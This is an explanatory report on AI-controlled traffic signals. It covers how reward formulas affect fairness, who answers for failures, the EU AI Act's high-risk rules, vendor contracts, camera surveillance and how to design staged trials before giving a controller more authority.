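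Even when a reward includes pedestrians, its exact formula affects how long people wait. *DeCoR* (2026) presents a system that plans street layout and signal timing together, and compares three rewards in simulation. The baseline multiplies the longest individual wait by the number waiting, so ten people with a longest wait of 30 seconds score the same as three with a longest wait of 100. Compared with the baseline, one revised reward cut total waiting time by 50% for vehicles and 6% for pedestrians, while the other cut it by 55% for vehicles and 15% for pedestrians. A city that looked only at the vehicle results would have little reason to prefer either revised reward over the other.

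### Equalising waits, and the cost in average delay

Rewards based on queue length can minimise total waiting time and still leave some drivers with intolerable delays, because queue length does not show how long each vehicle has waited. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fair Traffic Signal Control* (2021) makes this point and proposes a reward with an adjustable balance between throughput and fairness.

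*Efficiency and Equity are Both Essential* (2020) describes another way to set that balance. The controller receives a reward of τ^η for each vehicle that passes the light, where τ is the time the vehicle has spent at the junction and η is an equity factor. Suppose three cars have each been there for 20 seconds and one car on the side street for 90. If η is 0, every car counts as 1 and the three go first. If η is 0.5, the three still go first, because their combined reward is 13.4 and the lone car's is 9.5. If η is 1, the lone car goes first, with a reward of 90 against 60. The order changes when η is about 0.73, though few residents would recognise that number as a decision about their street.

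Riehl, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *FairSCOSCA*, took a more practical route by modifying the kind of adaptive control that cities already use. The vendors of SCOOT and SCATS keep their exact methods secret, so the team built its own approximation. It then tested two changes in a simulation of five junctions in Esslingen, Germany:

- A waiting-time penalty limits extra green for the busiest phase when vehicles on other approaches have built up long waits.
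- An early green helps a vehicle that has just missed the light. The controller takes a few seconds from the other street and returns them in the next cycle.

The table uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every driver has the same delay and approaches 1 when one driver has nearly all the delay.

| Controller | Gini coefficient | Longest delay (s) | Average delay (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cycle | 0.641 | 2,677 | 325 |
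| Max pressure | 0.577 | 1,247 | 145 |
| Ordinary adaptive control | 0.509 | 878 | 127 |
| With waiting-time penalty | 0.499 | 852 | 114 |
| With early green | 0.496 | 808 | 129 |

Riehl and colleagues link the Gini coefficient to egalitarianism and the longest delay to John Rawls's principle of improving the position of the worst-off. The early green did best on both measures, but the waiting-time penalty had the lowest average delay, so which version a city bought would depend on how it defined fairness.

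The paper's figures conflict on whether the waiting-time penalty increases average delay. In the figures above, the early green added only about one second to the average delay, and the penalty reduced it by 13 seconds, to 114. But another table, which separates main roads from side roads, shows average delay under the penalty rising from 135 to 143 seconds on the main road and from 141 to 144 on the side roads. Two groups with averages of 143 and 144 seconds cannot have a combined average of 114. Until the team explains the difference, a city should not assume that it can make waits more equal without increasing average delay.

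In the first table, moving from the fixed cycle to ordinary adaptive control makes a larger difference than adding the fairness changes. The simulation measured only vehicles, so its results don't cover pedestrians. Equality is a poor target by itself because, as Al Rafi and colleagues found, gridlock can satisfy it.

### Mirjalili: choose the goals before the system

Seyedali Mirjalili, a professor of artificial intelligence at Torrens University Australia, argues in *AI-powered traffic lights trialled* (2026) that cities should decide their public goals before turning to the technology. Mirjalili describes a junction beside a school at 8:30 am, where cars are queuing, a bus full of children is waiting, and some students and a cyclist want to cross. AI may reduce the total wait, but the city still has to decide who goes first.

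He adds that signals influence how people travel. If cars always get priority, more people may keep driving, so an AI traffic light can become "a quiet urban planner". He therefore wants councils to set goals for each place, such as safety near a school, priority for buses on a busy route and more time for pedestrians in a shopping area. He also wants them to explain those choices to the public.

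Mirjalili was writing about a trial planned for one junction in Petrie, Queensland, later in 2026. City of Moreton Bay's *Green light for Australia-first pilot of AI-powered traffic signalling* (2026) presents the aim mainly as cutting motorists' time at red lights. The system can also prioritise buses and cyclists, and its sensors will distinguish pedestrians from vehicles. If the pilot "proves successful", the council will try a more complex junction, but the announcement does not define success. If the council looks only at car queues, it could judge the pilot a success even if children wait longer to cross.

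A practical reason to choose goals early is that they determine which sensors a city needs. Pittsburgh had to look for pedestrian data years after its first installation.

There is also a case for showing what the technology can do before setting priorities. Karen Lightman, who directed the Carnegie Mellon centre that worked with Pittsburgh on Surtrac, told Mobility Lab that researchers do the first and policymakers then do the second. A council can hardly decide how much driver delay to accept for shorter pedestrian waits before it knows how many seconds those shorter waits would add to drivers' delays. It could first decide whose waits the system must measure and what limits apply, then choose how to weight those waits after seeing several options simulated on its own streets.

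### Could faster signals attract more traffic?

Shorter trips may also encourage people to drive more. The economists Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner found in 2011 that driving increased whenever an urban area added road capacity, according to Popular Science. Transport researchers call this induced traffic.

Better signal timing might have a similar effect because it also shortens trips and adds capacity. In the Webster example, the longer cycle raises the avenue's capacity from 933 to about 1,042 vehicles an hour in each lane. At a demand of 950, that leaves spare capacity of about 92. If the faster trip attracts 5% more drivers, they use up about half of it, and queues grow steeply as a road approaches its limit.

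The new trips are still worth something to the people who make them, and they may not cancel every benefit of better timing. If better timing cuts emissions per trip by 10%, traffic would have to grow by about 11% to wipe out the reduction.

However, the comparison with new lanes is uncertain. A signal project may save 20 seconds at a few junctions, which is unlikely to persuade anyone to move further from work or buy a second car. Drivers may also switch to the faster avenue from a parallel street, which increases traffic on the avenue without changing total driving in the city.

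The evidence from Pittsburgh does not settle the question. Popular Science writes that Surtrac improved flow in East Liberty without the spike in congestion that extra lanes would have caused, but it gives no traffic counts. The 5% rise in traffic during the original pilot could be seasonal. In 2015 one shop worker told Daniels that congestion had become "a lot worse", while a shop manager had noticed more people on foot rather than a spike in cars. The district was growing quickly at the time, so traffic might have increased even without Surtrac.

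A better test would count vehicles for several years on the retimed streets, on parallel routes and in a similar district that kept its old timings. A city could also give the extra capacity to other users before new drivers fill it. Popular Science suggests narrowing roads to make more room for walking and cycling, though the remaining lanes would then rely on the software to keep traffic moving, as in Wang's plan for Hangzhou.

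### Old timing plans have priorities too

Supporters of AI control can reply that conventional signals already favour some people over others. Webster's formula, for example, minimises only vehicle delay. NITC's *Pedestrian signal timing can be improved through control strategies at intersections* says that pedestrians often wait longer than drivers, and that most pedestrian planning has focused on safety rather than delay.

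Even the crossing times set by the safety standard, which no AI controller chose, are too short for some people. *Current pedestrian crossing times "unrealistic" for many with mobility challenges* (O'Rourke, 2025) reports on a study led by researchers at the universities of Bath, Birmingham and Exeter, which found that only 1.5% of older adults with mobility limitations comfortably walk fast enough for normal British crossing times.

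An old signal plan may not record the reason for such a choice. If an engineer set a 90-second wait outside a library 15 years ago to keep an avenue moving, the signal cabinet contains only the timing. A council can review an explicit objective that gives drivers a weight of 1 and pedestrians a weight of 2, and ask what would change if pedestrians had a weight of 3. Green's complaint about hidden priorities applies to the old plan as much as to the new software.

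The reply is convincing only if the city can read the weights and change them. If the vendor keeps them secret, a public consultation about the system will leave out the decision that matters most to people at the kerb. Publishing the weights is not enough if pedestrians are missing from the data, because a weight has no effect on waits that aren't recorded. The city also has to publish waits separately for drivers, bus passengers and pedestrians, since the Melbourne simulations show that equal weights can produce quite unequal results.

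Changing the objective also has to be practical. With a scheduler, an engineer could change a weight in the objective and recalculate the timings immediately. A learned controller would normally need to be retrained and retested, which takes time and may require the vendor's help. A city that cannot pay for this will have to keep the original objective.

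## Who answers for the system's decisions

Suppose a detector on the road between junctions A and B has read zero since 5 p.m., although the lane is busy. At 5:40 an AI controller set to minimise vehicle delay gives A a longer green because the detector shows an empty road ahead. The lane fills in four minutes. An ambulance carrying a patient joins the queue at 5:46. The dispatch centre's priority request turns the light at A green, but the cars in front can't move because the lane is full. The ambulance gets out at 5:52, and the patient is worse off because of the delay.

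The controller may not have caused all six minutes of the delay. If the ambulance would have lost two minutes in rush-hour traffic under the old fixed plan, the controller added four. Engineers could estimate the added delay by replaying the evening's recorded arrivals in a simulator under both sets of timings, if the recordings still exist.

At least five parties had a part in the delay, and each held different information.

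| Who | What they could have known | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | The detector had counted no cars for 40 minutes | Raw readings with times and error flags |
| Integrator, who connected the parts | Its software turned "no data" into "no cars" | Interface specification and acceptance tests |
| Vendor of the controller | The controller treats a zero as an empty lane | Test results and list of known failures |
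| Operator on duty | An alarm came up at 5:43 | Alarm log, including when it reached the screen |
| City | The contract set no target for emergency vehicles | Council papers, contract and earlier complaints |

Each party can blame someone else. The vendor can argue that the controller responded correctly to the data it received, and the supplier can argue that it sent an error flag. The only way to find out whether the integrator's software dropped the flag is to compare the supplier's file with the controller's input log. The operator is the easiest person to blame, because the roster shows who was on shift. But the operator had only three minutes to find one real alarm among dozens of false ones, and the city decided how many people to employ.

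Keeping the evidence takes little storage. If 1,300 junctions each store a 500-byte record every second, they produce about 56 gigabytes a day, or 10 terabytes in six months, which fits on a single large hard drive. Video needs far more space. A system that overwrites its logs after 30 days may have erased the evidence by the time a family finds a lawyer. In New York, for example, an injured person normally has 90 days to notify a city of a claim.

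### Does a program that minimises delay count as a safety component?

The European Union's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, which under Annex III include AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. Software that keeps signals from giving green to conflicting traffic clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a controller whose only goal is to reduce delay does.

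Recital 55, an explanatory passage in the European Union's AI Act, describes safety components of infrastructure as systems used to directly protect the infrastructure itself or people's health and safety, and a program that minimises delay does not directly protect either.

The Act's formal definition is wider than the recital, because it has always covered components whose failure endangers people or property as well as those that perform a safety function. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, kept both parts and explained that a component performs a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. It also exempted AI used solely for "performance optimisation" or "service efficiency" in matters unrelated to safety, but the exemption does not apply if a failure would endanger health and safety. The controller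 in the ambulance case has no protective purpose, so whether the definition covers it depends on whether its failure would endanger people or property.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) came out two months before the amendment and gave more weight to a system's purpose. They exclude systems that only optimise efficiency or cost. Yet their high-risk examples include a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights in response, on the grounds that it limits physical harm. That reasoning is strained, because a controller can adjust lights without protecting anyone.

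The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives an example closer to the ambulance case, a control system that can give some road users priority over others. The Commission treats this system as high-risk partly because a malfunction could cause gridlock and obstruct ambulances. The Act's definition allows a system to count as a safety component because of what its failure could cause, so a controller that sets the lights directly probably qualifies, even if its only objective is less delay. The guidelines are not binding, but Jones Day, in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), expects them to become a benchmark for regulators.

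A vendor could still argue that its system falls outside the category because a backup would prevent the harm. The Commission says regulators should take such backups into account. The argument works for conflicting greens, because the conflict monitor stops them. It is much weaker for the ambulance, because the monitor does not detect a full road. To rely on this argument, a city would need a separate device that ends A's green when cars stand still on the exit, without using the same broken detector.

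Avoiding machine learning may not keep a vendor's system from counting as AI either. The amended Act's list of AI types for certification bodies includes systems based on search and optimisation, so a scheduler such as Surtrac could qualify even though it isn't trained on data.

### Advice, and cities that are not "critical"

The Commission excludes traffic analysis from the high-risk category if it provides insights but does not directly trigger signal changes. Google's Green Light would probably be excluded, since city engineers decide whether to apply each recommendation. Traffic managers had asked for such a distinction. ERTICO's *TM2.0 calls for sector-specific engagement on AI Act guidelines* describes an open letter from a European industry platform that wanted regulators to separate advisory tools from autonomous systems with safety-critical effects. Some in the industry object to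 the high-risk label altogether. *To AI or not to AI* (2026), a programme entry for a conference session, presents the label as a burden on business and innovation.

The distinction is reasonable as long as the person really decides. A city could check this by recording how long each approval takes and how often staff refuse.

A larger gap is that the high-risk classification depends on who uses the system. According to the Commission's draft, an AI system in road traffic is high-risk only if its user is a "critical entity", an organisation that a member state has identified as essential under a separate directive on resilience. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out that the same system is not in this category when an organisation without that status uses it. The rules on critical entities also exclude public bodies for which traffic management is not an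 essential part of their general activity. A town hall that mainly runs schools, housing and social services might fit that exception.

Two neighbouring cities could therefore run identical software on the same avenue under different legal duties. Critical entities do not have to tell their suppliers that they have been designated critical, so the patient's family might not be able to find out which rules applied. Secrecy makes sense for a power station at risk of sabotage, but an attacker would probably gain little from learning that a city's traffic department has been designated critical.

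### The duties, and when they start

National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* places the main obligations for high-risk systems in Articles 8 to 27 of the Act. The company that develops the system or sells it under its own name is the "provider", and the organisation that uses it is the "deployer". Several of the Act's duties bear directly on the ambulance case:

- The provider must identify foreseeable risks, test the system against them and document the results. A dead detector is a foreseeable risk.
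- The system must record events automatically. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.
- People must be able to override the system or bring it to a safe stop.
- The deployer must give oversight to people with the necessary training, competence and authority.
- The provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 if someone has died. Indirect harm counts too.

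The reporting duty depends on the logs, because the provider must find a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, before the deadline applies. A provider that never receives the ambulance's location data may in good faith see only a queue that cleared after twelve minutes.

Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that the new dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready. Those standards would set out in detail how a vendor can comply. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

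Systems already in use have longer to comply. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, or earlier if their design changes significantly after December 2027. A city that installs a controller in November 2027 could therefore run it for 32 months after the main deadline before the duties apply. A private road operator with the same controller would have no final deadline unless the design changed significantly. It is unclear whether retraining a learned controller on new traffic data counts as a significant change.

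Even when the Act applies in full, it does little for residents. Normally, public bodies must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it, people affected by its decisions can ask for an explanation, and providers enter it in a public EU database. Systems for critical infrastructure, including road traffic, are exempt from the first two requirements and go into national registers instead of the database. The 2026 amendments left these exceptions in place. So a regulator could obtain the controller's logs, but the patient's family would have no right under the Act to learn why the light at A stayed green.

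### When the integrator becomes the provider

Cities often buy systems whose parts come from several companies. Under the Act, a company that changes an AI system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. If a vendor sells a program that recommends signal timings and an integrator connects it directly to the lights, the integrator becomes the provider and has to prove the safety of software it did not write.

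The original Act already required the first vendor to cooperate with the integrator, and the Omnibus specifies how. The vendor must provide technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. It can now be fined for a breach. But the duty does not apply if the vendor clearly stated that its product should not be turned into a high-risk system. A single sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave an integrator to meet all the obligations without the vendor's documents. The city should check for such a sentence before it signs, especially if the controller relies on a general-purpose language model whose developer never considered traffic signals.

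A provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must also agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. In the ambulance case, that agreement is the natural place to distinguish "no data" from "no cars".

These rules set out who must prevent and report harm, while other laws determine who pays for it. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person can ask a court to order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The directive can also apply to suppliers of a digital service that a product needs to work, and it gives the example of a continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. The data supplier in the table might therefore be liable alongside the vendor. The directive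 would not normally cover the city, which made no part of the system, so the city's liability would fall under national law.

### American cities and decisions that nobody studied

American signal standards are more thorough about what drivers and pedestrians see than about how long they wait. The national *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* covers the colours and sequence of the lights, the length of the yellow and the time pedestrians have to cross. A controller could meet all these rules and still cause traffic that blocks an ambulance.

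Public bodies in the United States are also often immune from claims over policy decisions, though the details differ by state. In Weiss v. Fote (1960), a leading New York case on signal timing, people hurt in a collision in Buffalo argued that a four-second clearance interval was too short. The state's highest court held that a jury could not overrule a timing that the city's safety board had approved after a study, unless the study was plainly inadequate or the plan had no reasonable basis. It added that a city has a continuing duty to review its plan in light of how it works in practice.

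Nobody studied the green that the controller chose at 5:40, but the city could argue that it had studied the controller and its limits, and that this study was the policy decision. That defence looks fairly strong if engineers tested how the system behaves when a detector fails, but weak if the city relied on a brochure. Earlier incidents also matter because the city has a duty to review. If the log showed that the same lane had been blocked three times that month, the city would struggle to claim that it had no reason to look again.

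Bounded control therefore has a legal advantage as well as a technical one. A named engineer can study, sign and, years later, defend a maximum green of 45 seconds on a given street. With full delegation, the city makes no separate decision about that street, so it would have to defend its choice of the whole system.

Few American rules deal specifically with AI in traffic signals. Montana's Right to Compute Act (2025) requires a risk management policy when an AI system controls a critical infrastructure facility, but a road junction probably does not count as a facility. For most cities, the contract with the vendor will matter more than any statute on AI.

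### Rail: an independent assessor before the change

Under the Omnibus, AI in products covered by certain sector laws, including the rail directive, is exempt from most of the Act's direct duties. The European Union's *Chapter XIII* (2024) instead amends the sector laws so that future rules under them must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account.

Rail companies follow a 2013 EU regulation on evaluating the risk of technical and operational changes. Before making a change that affects safety, a company must judge how significant the change is. It considers how bad a failure could be, how new and complex the technology is, and whether staff can monitor and reverse the change. A significant change requires a full risk assessment, which an independent body then reviews.

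This process works badly for software that keeps learning in service, because the assessor examines one version and the trains soon run under another. A railway can avoid the problem by freezing the software and treating each retraining as a new change. It can also limit what the software may do. Deutsche Bahn's ADA-PMB only recommends an order of trains, and separate safety equipment still keeps them apart, so a bad recommendation causes delay rather than a collision. Software that set the signals and points directly would need much stronger proof of safety.

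The AI Act requires no such outside check for road traffic, because providers of high-risk systems in critical infrastructure do their own conformity assessments. This lower standard is partly defensible, since a bad green light is much less likely to kill people than a wrongly set train route, which could kill hundreds of passengers. But a city can require an independent assessment in its tender and adopt the railway's rule that a retrained controller counts as a new one.

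### Who may switch it off, and what happens when the vendor leaves

Iteris' *CMU Surtrac Signal System*, an inventory entry, records that Carnegie Mellon University has an agreement with the city of Pittsburgh to operate Surtrac on the city's signals at specific locations. If the ambulance had been stuck at one of those junctions, the system's developer would also have been its operator. This arrangement puts the people who understand the scheduler best in charge of watching it, but it also means that the university would hold most of the evidence about its own system's mistake.

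The agreement should state which city employee can switch the system off at any hour without asking the operator, and it should rule out a financial penalty for doing so. If a vendor earns a share of the measured savings, every hour on the fallback plan reduces its income, and an engineer who expects the vendor to object may wait too long to switch the system off.

Ownership of the logs matters most after an accident, when the vendor has a reason to release them slowly. A contract that gives the city ownership may be of little use if the records stay on the vendor's servers in a format only the vendor can read. Daily copies to the city's own storage, in a documented format, solve both problems. The copies should include the controller's inputs as well as its decisions, so that investigators can trace a bad decision to a dead detector.

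Vendors also go bankrupt, sell their business or stop supporting a product, and a city may then have to write new fixed signal plans. For a city with 162 signalised junctions, such as Manchester, New Hampshire, writing four plans per junction at three hours a plan would take 1,944 hours, more than a year's work for one engineer. A contract can reduce this work by requiring the vendor to deliver usable fixed plans every six months, based on the controller's recent timings. The city would have a current fallback throughout the contract, and the vendor would have less power to raise its price at renewal.

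European cities can write the AI Act's duties into a tender whether or not they are critical entities. McCann FitzGerald notes that a critical entity can require compliance this way without revealing its status. A city that is not a critical entity would get logs, documentation and a stop function years before any law required them, though probably at a higher price.

### Manchester's $20 million

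Disclosure before the purchase matters too, because councils approve these systems based on promised benefits. Manchester completed a $2 million deployment at 22 downtown junctions in August 2026, with federal money. Its engineering firm, VHB, estimated that avoided crashes and reduced idling would benefit residents by $20 million a year, enough to match the project's cost in just over five weeks. Kurrant, a trade publication, reported in *City Of Manchester Activates Smart Traffic Signals* that no method supporting the estimate had been published.

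The few public figures allow a rough check. VHB counted an average of six crashes a year at each of 31 candidate junctions, about four of them involving a driver who ran a red light. At that rate, the 22 chosen junctions would have 132 crashes a year. If the new signals prevented a quarter of them and all the benefit came from crashes, each avoided crash would have to be worth about $606,000. That is far too high for minor collisions, but US transport officials value one prevented death at more than $13 million, so assuming the signals prevent a single death could account for most of the total. Savings from reduced idling would lower the required value per crash by an unknown amount.

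The estimate may therefore be reasonable, but a council member cannot tell without knowing how many deaths, injuries and hours it assumes. Manchester can check it more easily than many cities because VHB collected baseline data in July before activating the cameras on the 25th, and the federal grant requires reporting. Publishing the calculation alongside those data would let residents see which part of the estimated $20 million benefit materialized. A contract could require the vendor or consultant to release the method behind any benefit it announces.

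### Cameras that count cars and catch drivers

Cameras that measure queues can usually be used for other purposes too. The system that runs AI signals at 19 junctions in Beijing's Haidian district is also used for traffic enforcement, according to Beijing Daily. When a driver makes an illegal U-turn and one camera cannot read the number plate, the software follows the car's path and retrieves a clear image of it from another camera. The newspaper describes this as a change from single snapshots to automatic tracking across the whole area.

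Catching dangerous drivers is a legitimate goal and could make crossings safer. But the tracking requires a record of where each car went, while a signal controller needs only the number of cars in each lane. A city that approved cameras to shorten queues has not also approved recording people's journeys. City Brain expanded in the same way when it added alarms for "criminal activity".

The AI Act does little to restrict searches based on number plates or clothing. In its draft guidelines, the Commission says that these searches do not count as remote biometric identification, so they are not high-risk on that ground. European data protection law still applies to them and can have more effect. Kurrant reports that Amsterdam suspended an AI-adaptive signal programme after the Dutch data protection regulator intervened. In Houston, privacy objections to AI traffic cameras came only after the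 council had voted to buy them.

Manchester announced at launch that its cameras detect objects only, with no facial recognition and no automated reading of number plates. Such a promise is more reliable if the equipment limits what the cameras can share. If a camera processes images at the junction and sends out only counts, such as "seven cars, two cyclists", a later administration has little data to misuse. If it streams full video to a server, a software update can add plate reading, perhaps without a new vote. The contract should therefore require the council's approval for any new use of the cameras, and logs should record every search of stored images.

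Deleting all video would destroy footage that could show exactly when the ambulance entered the queue. A city could instead keep footage for a few days, preserve the relevant hour after a serious incident, and delete the rest.

### What a public register should contain

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers of their AI systems in 2020. Such a register would fill part of the gap that the AI Act leaves for traffic, and the Act does not prevent cities from publishing more than the law requires.

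The most contestable judgment in the classification, whether a controller is a safety component, can leave no public record under the Act. A provider that claims one of the Act's exceptions for a system listed in Annex III, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, has to document its reasoning and register the system. But a provider that decides its controller is not a safety component treats it as outside Annex III, so it has nothing to register.

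A useful register entry for a signal controller would list the objective and its weights, the junctions covered, the limits on green and red times, and the data collected. It would also name the official who can change those settings and the one who can switch the system off. A resident could read all this in five minutes, and it would be of little help to an intruder. An entry containing only "AI improves traffic flow" would meet a requirement to have a register, but residents couldn't use it to find out why the walk signal takes 90 seconds.

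The register should also list the dates of software updates and serious incidents. In the ambulance case, the family could then see whether the controller had been updated the week before and whether the same road had been blocked before. They would also know which logs to request before the city deleted them.

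## What a trial must show before the AI gets more authority

Residents can see in a public register which limits an AI controller works within, but the council still has to decide when to widen them. A cautious city would test the controller in stages, starting where mistakes do no harm, and give it more authority only after each stage goes well.

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
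|---|---|---|
| Simulation with induced faults | How the controller responds to dead detectors, late signals and closed lanes | How real drivers and pedestrians behave |
| Real signal controller in a laboratory | Whether street equipment accepts the AI's commands and handles errors | Whether traffic improves |
| Shadow mode | What the AI would choose on live data, and how often it would break a limit | What traffic would have done if the lights had followed the AI |
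| On/off trial | The effect on waiting times over weeks or months | Rare failures, crashes and slow changes in travel habits |
| Limited routine use | Whether ordinary staff can run and maintain the system for a year | What happens when one fault affects the whole city |
| Wider use | Long-term effects on traffic and crashes | Whether the next software version will work as well |

A retrained controller should repeat the early stages, at least briefly, before it returns to the street.

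### Simulation with induced faults

In a simulator, engineers can switch off a detector, delay a command or close a lane, and check whether the controller still does better than the city's fallback plan under the same fault. Each test needs more than one run. *sumoITScontrol* (2026), which describes a collection of standard controllers for the SUMO simulator, warns that chance differences in driving, lane changes and departure times can substantially alter results. It calls for repeated runs and formal statistical tests.

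Suppose trips average 120 seconds with the AI and 126 with a fixed plan, and each average varies by about 10 seconds from run to run. With one run of each, the 6-second gap could easily be luck, because the difference between two single runs typically varies by about 14 seconds. With 50 runs of each, the difference between the averages typically varies by only about 2 seconds, so the gap is convincing.

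Some software tries to repair bad readings before they reach the controller. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MDRC*, describe a program that reconstructs missing or corrupted detector data. They report that it cut average travel time by about 13% in simulations with sensor loss. They also replayed an hour of real roadside measurements with half the detector channels disabled. A replay can show whether the program fills the gaps correctly, but not whether traffic moves better, because the recorded cars can't respond to changes in signal timing.

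The program also works only if something else identifies the fault first. Li and colleagues skipped that step and applied the repair directly to the corrupted readings. A city should induce faults without alerting the system, because a detector that wrongly reads zero is more dangerous than one that reports an error.

### Real equipment in a laboratory

The next stage, called hardware-in-the-loop simulation, connects a real signal controller to simulated traffic. Zhang, Zachár and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Real-Time Phase Control in Traffic Signal Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation*, connected a commercial controller, housed in a laboratory cabinet without lamps, to a simulation of one four-way junction. Signal controllers normally run timing plans, so the team wrote software that turns each AI decision into a standard command and checks that the signal has changed.

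This software is meant to reject conflicting phases, and it ignores new commands until the current change is complete. If a change takes more than 10 seconds or the signal controller stops responding, the software sends no further commands until something triggers a recovery. In this design, the AI controller can trigger the recovery. A city may prefer to leave that decision to an operator, who can first find out why the commands stopped.

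The software added less than a millisecond on average, but that figure excludes the controller's reply and the time the lights take to change. The whole change took about 5.2 seconds, 5 of which were the yellow light and the all-red interval, when every approach has a red light.

The paper also contains a mistake that shows why engineers should try to make such checks fail. It says that a 1 in its conflict table marks two phases that must not run together, but the printed table puts the 1s on compatible pairs, including phases 1 and 5, which the experiment ran together. The software itself probably uses the correct values, since the test succeeded. An engineer who copied the printed table would block every safe pair and let dangerous ones through, leaving the hardware's own protection to stop them. Requesting a conflicting pair on purpose would expose the error in seconds.

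*Toward implementation of max-pressure control on Minnesota roads* (2024) reports a similar laboratory test of max pressure and concludes that cities can safely deploy it on North American signal hardware. The test supports that claim for the equipment, but it gives little evidence about safety on the road because all the road users were simulated.

A trial also needs to run for a long time. Li and colleagues, who claim only that a prototype is feasible, connected their program to physical sensors and a commercial controller for just over nine hours. It produced a decision in 99.79% of 32,389 cycles and missed about 68. If the misses were scattered, each left a gap of about a second and did little harm, but 68 in a row would have left the junction without a new decision for over a minute. A city should ask for the longest gap as well as the percentage. It should also ask for a run of several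 weeks, because software that slowly fills its memory may work perfectly for nine hours before failing.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the AI receives live data and records what it would do while the existing controller runs the lights. Engineers can count how often it would have exceeded a maximum red time, failed to produce a decision, or given a green light to a blocked road. They can also show the strangest decisions to staff who know the junction.

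Shadow mode cannot measure how much time the AI would save. If the AI would have ended the avenue's green after 20 seconds and the old controller held it for 40, the queues a minute later result from the old controller's timing. From then on, the AI is responding to traffic that its own choices would not have produced.

A trial with no failures also may not show that failures would be rare across a city. If nothing goes wrong in n junction-days, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence. Ten junctions without a bad decision for 30 days give 300 junction-days, so the rate could still be as high as about one failure per 100 junction-days. In a city with 1,300 junctions, that would be about 13 failures a day.

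### How far language-model agents have got

Few developers have tested systems built around language models outside a simulator. Sabir and colleagues reviewed research released between January 2023 and 3 August 2026 on large multimodal agents, which combine a language model with several kinds of transport data or tools. They grouped reports on the same system together, which produced 42 study families, and rated capability and testing separately.

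At the highest of the reviewers' four capability levels, the results of a system's own actions change its later decisions. Of the 42 families reviewed, 14 reached this level. For 13 of them, the most realistic test was a simulator that responds to the system's actions. The other reached controlled real-world evaluation, but for driving a car rather than running traffic signals. None of the 42 families reached sustained routine use, and none had substantive evidence of robustness. The reviewers rated that evidence partial in 28 families and inadequate in 14.

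Only four families dealt mainly with traffic signals and public transport operations. Two, including LLMLight, chose signal phases in simulators. A third produced traffic-control advice from fixed data, and the fourth, TransitGPT, wrote code to answer questions about transit timetables.

The review leaves out *Traffic-R1*, the language model that advised signal operators in a Chinese city for six weeks. *Traffic-R1* first came out in August 2025, well within the review's dates. It also seems to fit the subject, since it combines traffic data with written incident reports, and the reviewers included the similar LLMLight. They don't claim to have found every study, and they give no reason for leaving this one out.

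Including Traffic-R1 in the review would probably have added a second case of controlled real-world evaluation, because the review's scale accepts supervised and limited pilots. It would not have changed the finding on sustained use. The Traffic-R1 paper reports that cost, privacy and safety restrictions prevented longer field trials, and that the team could not analyse how hallucinations affect stability on a large scale.

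The ratings depend on one reviewer, who checked each family's sources with some help from AI tools. A repeat check reproduced 37 of the 42 ratings for testing. The review covers only public reports in English, so it probably misses trials that companies kept private. It also excludes controllers such as Surtrac and SCOOT, which have managed traffic signals on real streets for years, because they are not built around a language model or similar model.

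Sabir and colleagues propose that future experiments compare four versions under the same conditions: the specialist controller alone, the language model alone, the two together, and the two together with independent monitoring and a fallback. A city could run all four in simulation, then test only the first and last on real streets. The comparison would show what the language model adds, which a city can't learn by testing the whole system against an old fixed plan.

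### Designing an on/off trial

The city should choose at random when the AI is on. When the AI is off, the city should use the best realistic alternative, such as an up-to-date timing plan or a well-maintained adaptive system.

The Traffic-R1 trial switched controllers every week, so only two schedules were possible, depending on which controller went first. If the team had randomly assigned three of the six weeks to the model, there would have been 20 possible schedules. Even then, a model that had no effect on traffic would have had a 1 in 20 chance of getting the three best weeks.

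Assigning the AI to single days works better. Six weeks contain 30 weekdays, which form 15 pairs (two Mondays, two Tuesdays and so on). A coin toss decides which day in each pair uses the AI. This allows more than 32,000 possible schedules, and in each one the AI is on for half of the Mondays, half of the Tuesdays and so on.

The number of days depends on how much traffic varies:

days in each condition = 15.7 × (s / d)²

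Here s is the normal day-to-day variation in the outcome, and d is the smallest change the city wants to detect. The formula gives an 80% chance of detecting a change of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. If average delay varies by 10% from day to day, detecting a 10% change takes 16 days in each condition, or between six and seven weeks of weekdays in total. Detecting a 5% change takes 63 days in each condition, or about half a year in total. Storms or roadworks that affect several days in a row lengthen the trial.

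Traffic needs time to settle after each switch, so engineers can change controllers at 3 a.m. to let any queues clear before the morning peak. Daily switching also hides slow effects, because drivers won't change their routes for a controller that may be off the next day. After the daily phase, the city could keep the AI on or off for several weeks at a time, in random order.

The measurements should cover parallel streets and the junctions just outside the trial area, where a queue may have moved. They should also cover bus headways and pedestrians' waits, both the average wait and the longest 5%. At least some of the data should come from sensors that the AI does not use. If its cameras miss cars in the rain, the AI will serve those cars badly, and a report based on the same cameras will leave them out.

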